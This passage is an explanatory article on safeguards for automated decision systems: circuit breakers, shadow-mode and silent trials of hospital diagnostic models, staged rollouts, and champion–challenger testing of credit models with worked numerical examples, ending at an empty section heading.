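# Circuit breakers and shadow-mode trials for automated decision systems

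## What a circuit breaker and a shadow run are

An automated decision system is software that decides individual cases, such as whether to grant a loan, pay a bill or buy a share, without a person approving each one. A fault in such a system repeats as fast as the software runs. Organisations guard against this with shadow mode before the system acts and a circuit breaker once it does. In shadow mode, which hospitals call a silent trial, they run the system on live inputs and log its decisions but carry none of them out. A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that halts or restricts a system when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. Between the two there is often a staged rollout, in which the system acts on a small fraction of cases and the fraction grows only if set checks pass.

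### The five parts of a circuit breaker

The term "circuit breaker" comes from the electrical device that cuts the current when a circuit is overloaded. Programmers adopted it largely through Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* (2007). Programs often depend on other programs running elsewhere, as when a shop's website uses a payment service to authorise a card. If the payment service hangs, every request waits until it times out, the waiting requests pile up, and the website may fail as well. *Circuit Breaker* (Fowler, 2014) describes a simple breaker that wraps the call to the outside service and counts the timeouts. After five in a row the breaker acts, or "trips", and every later call returns an error at once without reaching the service.

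Every circuit breaker has five parts: a measured quantity, a limit, an action on tripping, a fallback state and a re-arm rule. In Fowler's example, the quantity is the number of consecutive timeouts, the limit is five, and the action is to refuse further calls. The fallback state is what happens in place of the system's normal work. In this example it depends on the calling program; a shop might queue the card authorisation for later or show the customer slightly stale data. The re-arm rule determines how a tripped system returns to operation, either automatically or by a person's decision.

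The quantity a breaker measures affects which patterns of failure trip it. Fowler's counter resets to zero after each success, so a service that repeatedly fails four times and then succeeds once will never trip the breaker, even though it fails 80 per cent of the time. Fowler calls his example a simple one for explanation and mentions a failure rate, such as 50 per cent, as a more sophisticated trigger. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* instead counts failures within a set interval, so that occasional errors spread over a long period do not trip the breaker.

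The terms follow electrical usage, so a closed breaker lets calls through and an open breaker blocks them. Fowler's simplest version stays open until someone resets it. His improved version waits for a fixed time and then enters a half-open state, in which it lets a trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes; if it fails, the wait begins again. Microsoft's version closes only after several successes in a row and reopens on a single failure.

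A timer is a crude guide to whether a fault has gone. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) compared timed release with release on a condition, using simulations of a prediction model whose incoming data becomes corrupted. Their controller responds by restoring the previous model and blocking retraining. One variant lifted the block after 5,000 cases, whatever the state of the data, while the other could lift it as soon as 200 cases in a row had passed a data-quality check. Accuracy did not measurably differ on the data stream planned for the test. The researchers then built a stream in which a genuine change in the data follows shortly after the corruption. In all 30 runs, the timer was still blocking retraining when the change arrived, and accuracy was 0.62, compared with 0.67 for release on a condition. Because they designed this stream to bring the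 problem out, the result shows that a timer can fail in this way but gives little indication of how often it will.

The term "circuit breaker" has another, unrelated use in AI research. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes a method of training a model to divert its internal representations away from harmful output. This method changes the model itself rather than halting it from outside.

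### Kill switches, limits on single actions, and alerts

A kill switch lets a person stop a system at once. It relies on that person's judgement rather than on a measured quantity and a limit, and it works only as fast as somebody notices the trouble. Many breakers include one. Fowler wants operations staff to be able to trip or reset a breaker by hand, and *Circuit breaker pattern*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, likewise allows administrators to force the circuit open or closed. Being able to force it closed carries a risk, because staff can also use it to keep the system running through a real fault.

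A limit on single actions, such as a rule that blocks any payment above $50,000, applies before each action and leaves the system running. It can prevent a harm outright, whereas a breaker usually trips only after some failures. threedots.tech's *Circuit Breaker* draws the same contrast between preventive preset rate limits and reactive breakers. But a $50,000 limit will let through a thousand wrong payments of $1,500, which only a rule that keeps a running total can catch.

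An alert informs people but doesn't change the system. Sadeghian and colleagues distinguish an alert, which logs the event and leaves the current model in service, from a rollback, which discards a newly introduced model and restores the old one. They use alerts when there are signs of trouble but too few confirmed outcomes to justify retraining, which is reasonable. Unlike an alert, a circuit breaker stops the system even if nobody reads the message.

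### Shadow mode and the trials that resemble it

Developers usually begin by running the system on past cases and comparing its decisions with what happened. This test can't harm anyone, and it measures accuracy with little effort because the outcomes are already on record. It can't establish whether today's cases resemble the old ones, or whether the live data feed delivers the same inputs as the test file. *Deploying Machine Learning Models in Shadow Mode* (2019) illustrates the problem with an invented bank, whose new credit model passes all its tests but then receives an outdated version of one input because of a mistake between two departments. Thousands of borrowers pay slightly too much interest for three months before anyone notices.

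Shadow mode would have given the bank a chance to catch the slip, because the new model would have run on the live feed while the old one kept setting the rates. The engineering essay *Shadow mode deployments* describes a real case in which a team trained text classifiers to decide when to send customers an automatic answer. The training data were old conversations with unreliable tags, so the team ran the classifiers in shadow mode, sent no answers, and had staff check a sample of the logged decisions. Within days the team knew what share of the proposed answers were right and what share of the suitable conversations the classifiers had found. Because it runs live, shadow mode can also expose timing faults. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found that, for embodied agents such as robots, it revealed unstable retries that isolated tests had missed entirely.

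A shadow run poses no new risk to the people whose cases pass through it, provided that the shadow system is sealed off, which takes work. The 2019 guide warns that a copied request must not collect a payment or send an email a second time. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on releasing software safely, adds that if the shadow and live systems share a cache, the copied traffic fills it and makes the new version look faster than it is. Even a sealed run leaves a counterfactual gap, because nobody carries out the shadow system's decisions and so nobody learns what would have followed from them. For example, the log can show that the system would have refused a customer, but not what the customer would have done next.

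A staged rollout has real consequences, but it limits them to the people in the first small share, called the canary. In Google's example, a faulty release fails 20 per cent of requests but receives only 5 per cent of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 per cent, instead of 20. This dilution can also hide the fault, because a monitor of the whole service may not distinguish 1 per cent from ordinary noise. Google therefore counts errors separately for the canary and for the remaining traffic, called the control, and rolls back the release if the two error rates differ too much. Google advises against replacing the old version completely and comparing results before and after, because behaviour differs between, say, a weekend and a Monday regardless of the software.

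This kind of caution can also reduce performance. When Sadeghian and colleagues removed the canary from their controller, its net score rose on 11 of 13 data streams, largely because the canary had been blocking better retrained models. Those figures assume that the penalty for retraining is no greater than the penalty for one wrong prediction, and the scoring counts every wrong prediction equally. Equal weighting suits a weather forecast better than a payment system, where a single error can outweigh thousands of small gains.

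A randomised comparison, or A/B test, assigns cases by chance to the old or new system and compares the results. Everyone assigned to the new system bears the risk of its faults, and everyone left with the old one may miss a benefit. The organisation learns which system does better and by how much, because chance assignment rules out most other explanations for the difference. *Shadow mode deployments* distinguishes staged rollouts from experiments by their purpose. A staged rollout is meant to end with the new system everywhere, while an experiment ends with whichever variant wins. Google, however, describes canarying as effectively an A/B test. Usage differs partly because of scale. A canary small enough to limit harm is often too small to measure a modest improvement, which requires an experiment that puts many more people at risk.

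### An invoice system from shadow mode to full operation

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts offline and simulator tests first, then shadow mode, then a limited canary, and full operation only after someone has also tested the rollback and the monitoring. A hypothetical company illustrates the later steps. It receives 20,000 supplier invoices a month, worth $1,500 each on average. Clerks now approve the invoices that match an order and a delivery, and the company wants software to do this.

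For two months the clerks keep deciding every invoice while the software logs what it would have decided. Auditors then draw 1,000 invoices at random from those the software would have approved and check each by hand. The company can tolerate wrong approvals in at most 0.5 per cent of cases, and it lets the software proceed only if the auditors find no more than one wrong approval. If the true error rate were 0.5 per cent, they would expect to find five, and would find one or none about 4 per cent of the time. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, calls a check statistically sound at a given level if the chance of passing an unacceptable system does not exceed that level, so this check is sound at 4 per cent. It is also strict, since software with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent, a fifth of the company's limit, would still fail about one time in four.

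Next the software makes the actual decisions for 2 per cent of suppliers, drawn at random. That comes to about 400 invoices and $600,000 a month. The company draws whole suppliers because a supplier may resend an invoice that the software refuses. If the company drew single invoices, the second copy could go to a clerk and distort the comparison. After two months and about 800 invoices, the company counts how many led to a dispute or a reversed payment. One per cent of the clerks' decisions do, so eight would be normal, and the company ends the trial if it counts 14 or more. It also ends the trial if the outcomes have not come in by a set date. Sadeghian and colleagues build the same rule into their canary, which reverts to the old model when results are late.

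Software as good as the clerks would reach 14 by chance about 3 per cent of the time. Software twice as bad would stay below 14 in more than a quarter of such trials, and an error that occurs once in 10,000 invoices would most likely not appear at all. These figures overstate the check's reliability, because they treat invoices as independent when disputes tend to cluster by supplier. If the software passes, the company repeats the comparison at 10 and 50 per cent, where the larger number of invoices makes it more precise.

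At full operation the software handles 1,000 invoices a day and approves about $187,500 in a normal hour. The company guards it with a circuit breaker:

| Part | In the invoice system |
|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Total value approved in the past hour |
| Limit | $500,000 |
| Action on tripping | Stop all approvals and hold payments that have not yet gone to the bank |
| Fallback state | Clerks decide, taking the invoices nearest their due date first |
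| Re-arm rule | The finance manager restarts the software once staff have found the cause, for 2 per cent of suppliers on the first day |

The fallback state has limited capacity. If 1,000 invoices arrive each day and the company has kept only enough clerks to process 400, the backlog grows by 600 each day the software is off, and within a week or two payments to suppliers will be overdue. A fallback that cannot handle the workload puts pressure on the manager to re-arm the breaker early.

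Suppose a fault makes the software approve ten times the normal value. The hourly total passes $500,000 and trips the breaker after about 11 minutes, by which time the software has wrongly approved about $310,000. If the software instead pays every invoice twice, the hourly total rises to $375,000 and stays there, so the breaker never trips and the company overpays by $1.5 million a day. A lower limit would catch the double payments but cause more false trips (halts when nothing is wrong) on busy days. A limit on single actions that refuses any invoice number already paid would work better.

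Two questions apply to this company and to any real deployment: what could the trial have revealed, and what could the halt have prevented? If a software update introduced the double payments after the rollout, a shadow run beforehand could not have exposed them, however long it lasted. If they arise only with a rare type of invoice, the trial could have exposed them only if such an invoice arrived while it was running. What the halt could have prevented depends on whether the breaker tripped before the harm became final. The $310,000 is recoverable while it waits in the company's own payment queue, but it may be gone for good once it reaches a stranger's bank account.

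## Silent trials of diagnostic models in hospitals

Hospitals use silent trials to test models that estimate whether a patient has a disease or is about to get worse, based on a scan, a blood result or a heart trace. The counterfactual gap is narrower than for a refused loan, because the hospital usually learns within days or months whether the patient was ill, even if it doesn't act on the model's warning.

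### The steps of a silent trial

The team first connects the model to the live data feed. Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2022) describe this step in *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* for a children's intensive care unit in Toronto, where signals from bedside monitors can arrive late, out of order or not at all. They replayed old signals through the new software and compared the results with those of an existing program. They also timed the software and found a median delay of under five seconds, though one delay in ten exceeded a minute.

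The team then locks the model, leaving the software and the alarm threshold (the score above which the model raises an alarm) unchanged until the trial ends. If developers adjusted the model after each mistake, the final accuracy figure would combine results from several different versions.

During a silent trial, the software stores its predictions where the staff treating the patients can't see them. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes such a trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months. Hiding the predictions keeps patients safe. It also protects the measurement, because doctors who acted on a prediction could change the outcome the team later checks it against.

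In a silent trial, the team checks the model's predictions once the outcomes are known. Length of stay is easy to check because every discharge has a date. For a diagnosis, the team must decide what counts as the right answer and how long to wait for it.

The team should write the rule for deciding whether to go ahead before the trial starts, because a hospital that picks its pass mark after seeing the results can always find one that the model meets. *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* argues that trial protocols should define thresholds and the response to each in advance. For example, the protocol should state whether the team will modify the model, restrict its use, monitor it more closely or abandon it if it performs worse for one group of patients. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds that, before the next stage, the team should document stress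 tests on difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants.

### What the published trials measured

Hospitals carry out these steps in very different ways. Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues surveyed the practice in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026). A scoping review maps the research in a field without combining the results into one estimate. According to the preprint, the reviewers searched three databases for work published from 2015 to 2025, found 891 articles and included 75.

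The great majority of the 75 studies reported technical measures of performance. A common one is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen well one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Far fewer studies reported checking the model's outputs against a diagnosis established on site, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. This gap weakens the accuracy figures, which cannot be more reliable than the diagnoses used to calculate them. The reviewers also found relatively little about involving staff and patients, or about how people would work with the tool.

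The reviewers found no formal guidelines for silent trials in health care, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (February 2026) repeated the point. An international consortium called CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, aims to write them. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) want silent trials to cover accuracy, fairness to local patients, data security, the choice of alarm thresholds and the fit with daily work. Melissa McCradden leads CANAIRI and co-wrote the scoping review, so the group that found guidelines missing overlaps with the group that plans to write them. She wants hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before they adopt an AI tool.

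### A kidney model and a change of file format

In hydronephrosis, a kidney swells because urine doesn't drain properly. Some cases resolve without treatment and others need surgery. To tell them apart, doctors repeat ultrasound scans for several years, and some infants also undergo tests that involve a catheter and a radioactive tracer. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model meant to predict from ultrasound images alone which kidneys would need surgery.

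The team had trained the model on 1,643 observations from 294 patients. From August to December 2020, the model ran silently on new patients at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The table shows results for the version that uses only images, except for one attempted repair. Sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys that the model flags, and specificity is the share of unobstructed kidneys that it leaves unflagged.

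| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, original model | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with age and side of kidney added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, images converted to the original format | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney. The team had set its alarm threshold to aim for 90 per cent sensitivity because a missed obstruction would be especially harmful. A rule that required only 90 per cent sensitivity to proceed would have passed this model, even though it did not distinguish obstructed kidneys from the rest. The rule also needs a limit on false alarms.

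Kwong and colleagues first suspected that a change in the patients had caused the drop in performance. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, and the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted. Giving the model the patient's age and the kidney's side made almost no difference. The researchers then found that the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Putting the new images through the same cropping and processing as the training images did not help, but saving them as JPEGs and reloading them raised the AUROC to 0.84. The paper lists several kinds of drift, but the JPEG conversion accounts for nearly all of the recovery.

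Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) comment in *AI as an intervention* that reviewing the differences beforehand could have saved time and resources. That is probably true of a file format, which takes minutes to check. But it is hard to know what to check, and the team's first two guesses were wrong.

The researchers had used the same patients to find the repair, so the 0.84 is not a fair test of the repaired model. They retrained the model on the old and new data together and ran a second silent trial, with 711 observations. The result was good, but the evidence is weaker than that number suggests, because the observations came from 202 patients, of whom only 28 had an obstruction, and the analysis treated repeated scans of one child as independent. "Obstructed" also meant that the child had surgery, a decision that depends partly on the surgeon and the family.

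During the silent period, the team studied ease of use and the views of patients and families as well as accuracy. Untrained users needed less than a minute to get a prediction. Of 44 patients and families who answered a questionnaire, 68 per cent supported using AI in their care. Some of the others feared that it would replace their contact with the doctor.

### Intensive care without a clear diagnosis

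Tonekaboni and colleagues plan to test a model that estimates whether a child in intensive care is about to deteriorate. No laboratory result can confirm or rule this out, so the developers trained the model on cardiac arrests as a stand-in, but children deteriorate in many other ways. Correct warnings can also look like false alarms in the record, because staff who haven't seen the model's high score may prevent the crisis on their own.

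The protocol therefore uses clinical judgement as the standard of comparison. The evaluators are medical trainees who work in the unit but are not responsible for patients' care while they take part. An evaluator goes to a bed, scans a code on it and enters an estimate of the child's risk. The screen shows the model's estimate only after this, and the evaluator can correct it and note the reasons. The team can then compare the model with a judgement that it hasn't influenced. The difference between the evaluator's first and second judgements shows how much seeing the model's estimate changed the evaluator's mind.

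The unit has 42 beds and admits about 200 patients a month, so six months could yield assessments of up to 1,200 children. The paper describes the planned trial and reports no results. If the model detected a decline before any trainee could, the comparison would at first count the early warning as an error, and only the child's later course could correct it.

### Why most alarms can be false when the model is accurate

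Consider a model with 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, and a disease that 2 per cent of patients have. Among 10,000 patients, 200 are ill and 9,800 are not. The model flags 160 of the ill patients and misses 40. It also flags a tenth of the others, which is 980 people. The share of alarms that are true, known as the positive predictive value, is therefore

160 / (160 + 980) = 0.14,

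or about one in seven.

Overall accuracy does not show how many of the alarms are false. The model is correct for 8,980 of the 10,000 patients, or about 90 per cent, but a program that never raised an alarm would be correct for about 98 per cent. For half of the alarms to be true at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise from 90 to about 98.4 per cent.

The share of alarms that are true also depends on where the hospital uses the model. In a specialist clinic where 10 per cent of patients have the disease, 47 per cent of the same model's alarms would be true. Joshi and colleagues give the example of models that detect structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Developers can check such a model only on patients who have also had an ultrasound of the heart, which supplies the diagnosis. The share of true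 alarms may be different among all patients who have an ECG, because the disease is not equally common in the two groups. A silent trial should therefore run on the patients for whom the hospital intends the model.

The AUROC doesn't reveal the problem, because it doesn't depend on how common the disease is. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a model that predicted deaths in hospital after surgery with an AUROC of 0.874. The area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are true, averaged over the possible thresholds, was only 0.111. Anaesthetists' usual rating of a patient's fitness scored 0.814 and 0.103, so the model looks clearly better than the rating by AUROC but hardly different by precision-recall area. Even the repaired kidney model produced many false alarms. Only about one in five of the kidneys it flagged in the second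 silent trial was obstructed, by the figures in the table.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes a shadow-mode trial used to choose how many false alarms to accept from commercial software at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester, England. The software can detect 124 kinds of finding on a chest X-ray, and each hospital must decide which ones should move an X-ray to the front of the reporting queue. In June and July 2024 the software analysed 13,802 X-rays requested by family doctors, and staff saw none of its output. The researchers compared these results with those from 1,282 earlier X-rays of patients with confirmed lung cancer.

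The clinicians considered three lists of findings. A list of 18 caught 91 per cent of the confirmed cancers and would have moved 11 per cent of the family doctors' X-rays forward. A list of 41 caught 97 per cent but would have moved 38 per cent forward. The clinicians chose a list of 32, which caught 96 per cent and would have moved 22 per cent forward. With that list, about one in 23 prioritised X-rays would come from a patient with cancer. Going from 32 findings to 41 would have caught about two more cancers among the 13,802 X-rays, and each would have required more than 1,100 extra priority readings. To make this trade-off sensibly, a hospital needs to know how often each finding occurs among its own patients, and shadow mode supplied that information.

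The accuracy figures are weaker. Nobody checked which of the 13,802 patients had cancer. The researchers assumed that 1 per cent did, and describe their results as modelled and indicative. They report that 99.95 per cent of X-rays left in the ordinary queue would be free of cancer, but on the same assumption so would 99 per cent of all X-rays. The 1,282 confirmed cases included only cancers for which the original report had noted an abnormality, so the trial shows little about tumours that radiologists overlook. Some of the researchers are affiliated with Annalise.ai, which makes the software, or Sectra, whose platform ran it.

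### How staff would have responded

A false alarm on a reporting queue disrupts the order of a radiologist's work for a few minutes, while one at a bedside interrupts a nurse. In both cases the benefit to patients depends on what people do with the model's output. A silent trial cannot measure this benefit, because nobody receives the output.

Staff who meet six false alarms for every true one may develop alarm fatigue and start to answer slowly or not at all. If they acted on only half of the true alarms in the example above, they would help 80 of the 200 ill patients, and the sensitivity in practice would be 40 per cent instead of the 80 per cent recorded in the silent trial.

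Over-reliance has the opposite effect. The same model misses 40 ill patients. Suppose that doctors working without it would notice 30 of them. Once the model is in use, doctors may take the absence of an alarm as reassurance and overlook some of those 30. A silent trial can't reveal this loss, because doctors don't see the model's output during the trial and so can't rely on it.

An alarm can also change treatment by prompting an extra scan, an earlier drug or a transfer to intensive care, each of which can help or harm the patient. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat a model as an intervention, like a drug, whose effect is the difference between patients' outcomes with it and what those outcomes would have been without it. Accuracy doesn't measure this effect, because a correct warning achieves nothing if doctors have already begun the right treatment or if no treatment works.

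It is unclear how often these responses occur in practice. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development. They found signs of over-reliance (automation bias) and added workload, but described the direct evidence from live use as limited and weighted towards radiology. The intensive-care protocol in Toronto would measure one part of the response, how much a visible score changes a trainee's opinion. But the trainees aren't treating the patients and choose when to consult the model, so their answers can't show how a nurse responds after many alarms on a night shift.

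Trials with people who use the output can fill some of this gap. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of software that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. The software first ran silently for three months on 884 notes. Then 17 research staff reviewed notes with and without it, in a randomised order. With the software, the median time per note fell from about seven minutes to four. The odds of getting every label right rose by a factor of 1.45, although the data are compatible with almost no improvement.

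Agreement between the reviewers rose much more. For the severity of current side effects, it went from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But the severity grades overall were not clearly more accurate. Over-reliance would produce this pattern, because reviewers who accept the same suggestion agree with each other even when it is wrong, but the pattern doesn't prove over-reliance. The silent phase could not have revealed over-reliance, because the model's suggestions were hidden. The study is also limited because the reviewers were labelling notes and made no treatment decisions.

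A trial can show whether a model improves patients' outcomes only if the model affects their care. Tonekaboni and colleagues cite a 2020 multi-hospital study by Escobar and colleagues, in which nurses monitored a model's alarms remotely and passed on their concerns to rapid-response teams. Mortality fell under this system. Because the alarms went to the nurses first, the result applies to the model and the nurses' review together, and a hospital that sent the same alarms straight to the bedside could not assume the same result.

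Supporters of silent trials can reply that the method is meant only to screen out failures. Kwong and colleagues place it second of three stages, after development and before a clinical evaluation in which the model influences care. Joshi and colleagues also recommend silent trials, partly because randomised trials are expensive. The reply is sound for the kidney model, since software that flags every patient can be rejected without a trial involving clinicians. For models that pass the silent trial, however, the reply assumes that the third stage takes place. In the process Bramley and colleagues describe, the chosen list of findings goes live after local safety approval, and monitoring follows. They call for prospective studies in several centres, but approval does not depend on completing them. If the list goes live before those studies, the first evidence about delays to the X-rays left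 in the ordinary queue would come from patients already affected.

### When the hidden model flags a patient in danger

Suppose a model in a silent trial estimates that a child has a very high risk of cardiac arrest, and a researcher who sees the score believes the care team is unaware of the danger. Telling the team would break the silence, but the child might die if the researcher says nothing.

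Drug trials have a procedure for a similar conflict. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, guidance on writing trial protocols, recommends that researchers state when staff may find out which treatment a participant is receiving, for example to reduce an immediate risk. Staff should then learn only that participant's treatment. A silent trial could adopt the same rule, but staff would learn the model's estimate, whose reliability the trial has yet to establish, rather than a fact about the patient's treatment. In the first kidney trial, passing on every warning would have meant reporting every child.

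*Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development* sets out four conditions for a duty to rescue. A person has this duty only if they are part of the situation, they are able to help, nobody else is better placed to help, and helping doesn't require sacrificing something equally important. In a silent trial, it is doubtful whether the researcher is the person best placed to help. The doctors at the bedside can examine the child and the researcher usually can't, which favours leaving the matter to the doctors. But if the model has detected something the doctors have missed, only the researcher knows about it.

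Ethicists disagree about a related problem, how researchers should handle unexpected signs of disease in brain scans or genetic data. *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings* argues that a duty to disclose such findings implies, in principle, that researchers should sometimes look for them. It concedes that the costs and uncertain benefits may rule this out at present. *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies* denies that a duty of easy rescue requires researchers to look for and disclose such findings, because false positives burden participants, avoiding them takes resources, and even a correct finding may not benefit the person. These objections are strong against passing on every alarm when six in seven are false, but much weaker against passing on a few very high scores that a doctor could check in minutes.

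A protocol can use that difference. In the earlier example, suppose a stricter threshold flags only 40 per cent of the ill patients and 0.5 per cent of the others. Among 10,000 patients, it would produce 80 true alarms and 49 false ones, compared with 1,140 alarms in total at the ordinary threshold. A doctor outside the care team could review those 129 cases and contact the ward when an examination or the patient's record supports the warning. The researchers would have to log each contact, because these patients' outcomes would no longer show what ordinary care would have produced. The doctor would also have to review alarms quickly, because a review the next morning would be too late to help prevent a cardiac arrest overnight.

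A protocol that lets staff act on the model's output also affects consent, because it alters care, if only for a few patients. The ethics board in Toronto waived individual consent partly because the trial would not alter anyone's care. *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues that researchers should at least tell patients when an AI trial may affect clinical decisions.

The case for withholding a model's warnings also weakens as evidence accumulates that they are reliable. Nobody knows at the start whether they are, but if three months of data showed that most of the very high scores were correct and came hours before the staff noticed a problem, the researchers would have good reason to act on the next such score. The protocol should therefore name an independent reviewer to examine the interim results on a set date, with authority to end the silent phase early.

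## New credit models run beside the old one

The counterfactual gap is wider in lending than in hospitals because a declined applicant has no loan to repay. This limits what a lender can learn about a new credit model from a shadow run, however long the run lasts.

### Champion and challenger

Lenders call the model that decides applications the champion and the model that might replace it the challenger. In shadow mode, both models score every application, but only the champion's decision takes effect. Some lenders also use the term "champion–challenger" for a live split, in which the challenger decides a small random share of applications. This live split is a staged rollout and produces evidence that a shadow run can't.

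Consider a hypothetical lender with 1,000 applicants for loans of the same size. It earns $400 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $3,600 on a default, so nine good loans pay for one bad one. A group of borrowers is profitable if fewer than 10 per cent of them default. After a year the lender compares the two models' decisions with the borrowers' behaviour:

| Champion | Challenger | Applicants | What the lender learns |
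|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | 520 | 26 default |
| Approves | Declines | 80 | 12 default |
| Declines | Approves | 200 | Nothing |
| Declines | Declines | 200 | Nothing |

The run does say something about the 80 borrowers whom only the champion approved. Fifteen per cent of them defaulted, so the lender would have been $16,000 better off had it declined them all, although with so few borrowers the true rate could still be below 10 per cent. The 200 applicants whom both models declined don't affect the choice between the models, since they would get no loan either way. (They matter if the lender wants to know whether both models are too strict.)

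The lender does not know how many of the 200 applicants whom only the challenger would approve would default. The challenger would lend to 720 people in all, and 26 of the other 520 defaulted. Its default rate could therefore be anywhere from 3.6 per cent, if none of the 200 defaulted, to 31.4 per cent, if all of them did, compared with 6.3 per cent for the champion.

The counterfactual gap can be stated exactly. Let A be the champion's decision and B the challenger's, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and let Y be 1 if the applicant would default when given the loan. The shadow run supplies estimates of P(Y=1 | A=1, B=1) and P(Y=1 | A=1, B=0). It supplies no estimate of

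P(Y=1 | A=0, B=1),

the default rate among people whom the champion declines and the challenger would approve. With ten times as many applicants, the lender would know the first two rates more precisely and would still know nothing about this one. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named the difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*: the decision itself determines which cases ever receive an outcome, or label.

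Even for the 520 applicants whom both models approve, the lender observes repayment only on the champion's terms. Some of those borrowers might have behaved differently if the challenger had set a higher interest rate or a larger loan.

Comparing the models only on the 600 loans the lender made tends to favour the challenger. The lender has already rejected everyone the champion scored poorly, so the champion's scores for the remaining borrowers span a narrow range and appear to distinguish good risks from bad ones poorly. The lender did not use the challenger's scores to select borrowers, so their range has not narrowed in the same way.

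### Guessing how declined applicants would have behaved

The cheapest remedy is reject inference, which assigns an estimated outcome to each declined applicant. In the simplest version, the lender fits a model to the borrowers it accepted and uses it to predict defaults among the applicants it declined. If the model predicted an 8 per cent default rate for the 200 disputed applicants, the lender would expect 16 defaults and a profit of $16,000 from approving them.

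That figure is right only if declined applicants would default as often as approved ones with the same recorded characteristics. They may well default more often, because a loan officer may have turned some of them down for something that wasn't in the file, such as an evasive answer about a job. If their true default rate were twice the predicted one, the lender would lose $48,000 instead. The shadow run can't reveal this error because the lender has used predicted outcomes for these applicants in place of real ones.

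Crook and Banasik (2004) tested two common forms of reject inference in *Does reject inference really improve the performance of application scoring models?* They used data from a lender that had accepted almost everyone, so they could hide the riskier applicants' outcomes and then check the inferences against them. They found little or no improvement over ignoring the declined applicants.

Credit bureau records are a better source because they may show whether a declined applicant took a similar loan from a competitor and repaid it. But this evidence exists only for applicants whom another lender accepted, who are probably safer than the rest, and it reflects repayment on that lender's terms.

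### Approving ten applicants at random

The lender can also get the missing evidence by lending to a random sample of the disputed applicants and accepting any losses. Suppose it lends to 10 of the 200, and 2 default. The estimated default rate for the group is 20 per cent, which implies 40 defaults among the 200 and a loss of $80,000 from approving them all.

Because the draw was random, this estimate needs no assumption about why the champion declined these people, but it is very imprecise. The standard exact 95 per cent interval for 2 out of 10 runs from 2.5 to 55.6 per cent, or from about 5 defaults to about 111 in the whole group. If the lender approved everyone in the group, it would make $60,000 with 5 defaults and lose about $364,000 with 111. Even if the group's true default rate were 10 per cent, at which the lender would break even, 26 per cent of such draws would contain two or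 more defaults.

A perfect result wouldn't have shown that the challenger was right either. If one in five such applicants defaulted, all ten loans would still be repaid about 11 per cent of the time. With a sample of ten, only a bad result would have been convincing, because a group that broke even would produce four or more defaults only about once in 80 samples.

To estimate a rate near 20 per cent to within 5 percentage points, the lender would have to approve about 110 of the 200. Alternatively, if 200 such applicants arrived every month, it could approve 10 a month for about two years. The estimate would then mix borrowers from different economic conditions, and the challenger might be out of date by the time the last loans matured.

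The lender lost $4,000 on the ten loans, because two defaults lost $7,200 and the eight repaid loans earned $3,200. That is small compared with the losses it might avoid, but a sample of 110 loans with the same default rate would cost $44,000. Lenders can reduce the cost by making smaller loans, but the results may not hold for larger ones, because a borrower who repays $500 may not be able to repay $5,000.

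### Whether a lottery for loans is fair

The lottery doesn't make the 190 applicants who lose the draw worse off, because they are treated as they would have been without it. But it gives two people with the same prospects different answers by chance. The more serious objection is that the two borrowers who defaulted now have debts they can't pay and a damaged credit record, and the lender's own champion model had predicted that they were a poor risk. They applied for the loan, but nobody told them that they were part of a test.

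The existing practice also harms people. If the champion declines nearly everyone with a short credit history, such as recent immigrants, those people never get the chance to show they would repay, and the next model learns from data in which they hardly appear. Random approvals are one of the few ways to break this cycle. The case for them is reasonably strong if the lender limits them to applicants the challenger predicts will repay, tells applicants that it runs such tests, and is lenient with those who fall behind.

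The law may impose a similar restriction. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive lets a lender grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations. A lender could try to rely on the challenger's assessment for the 200 disputed applicants. It could not do so for applicants both models decline, although their outcomes would help it train a better model.

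### Weighting each loan by its chance of approval

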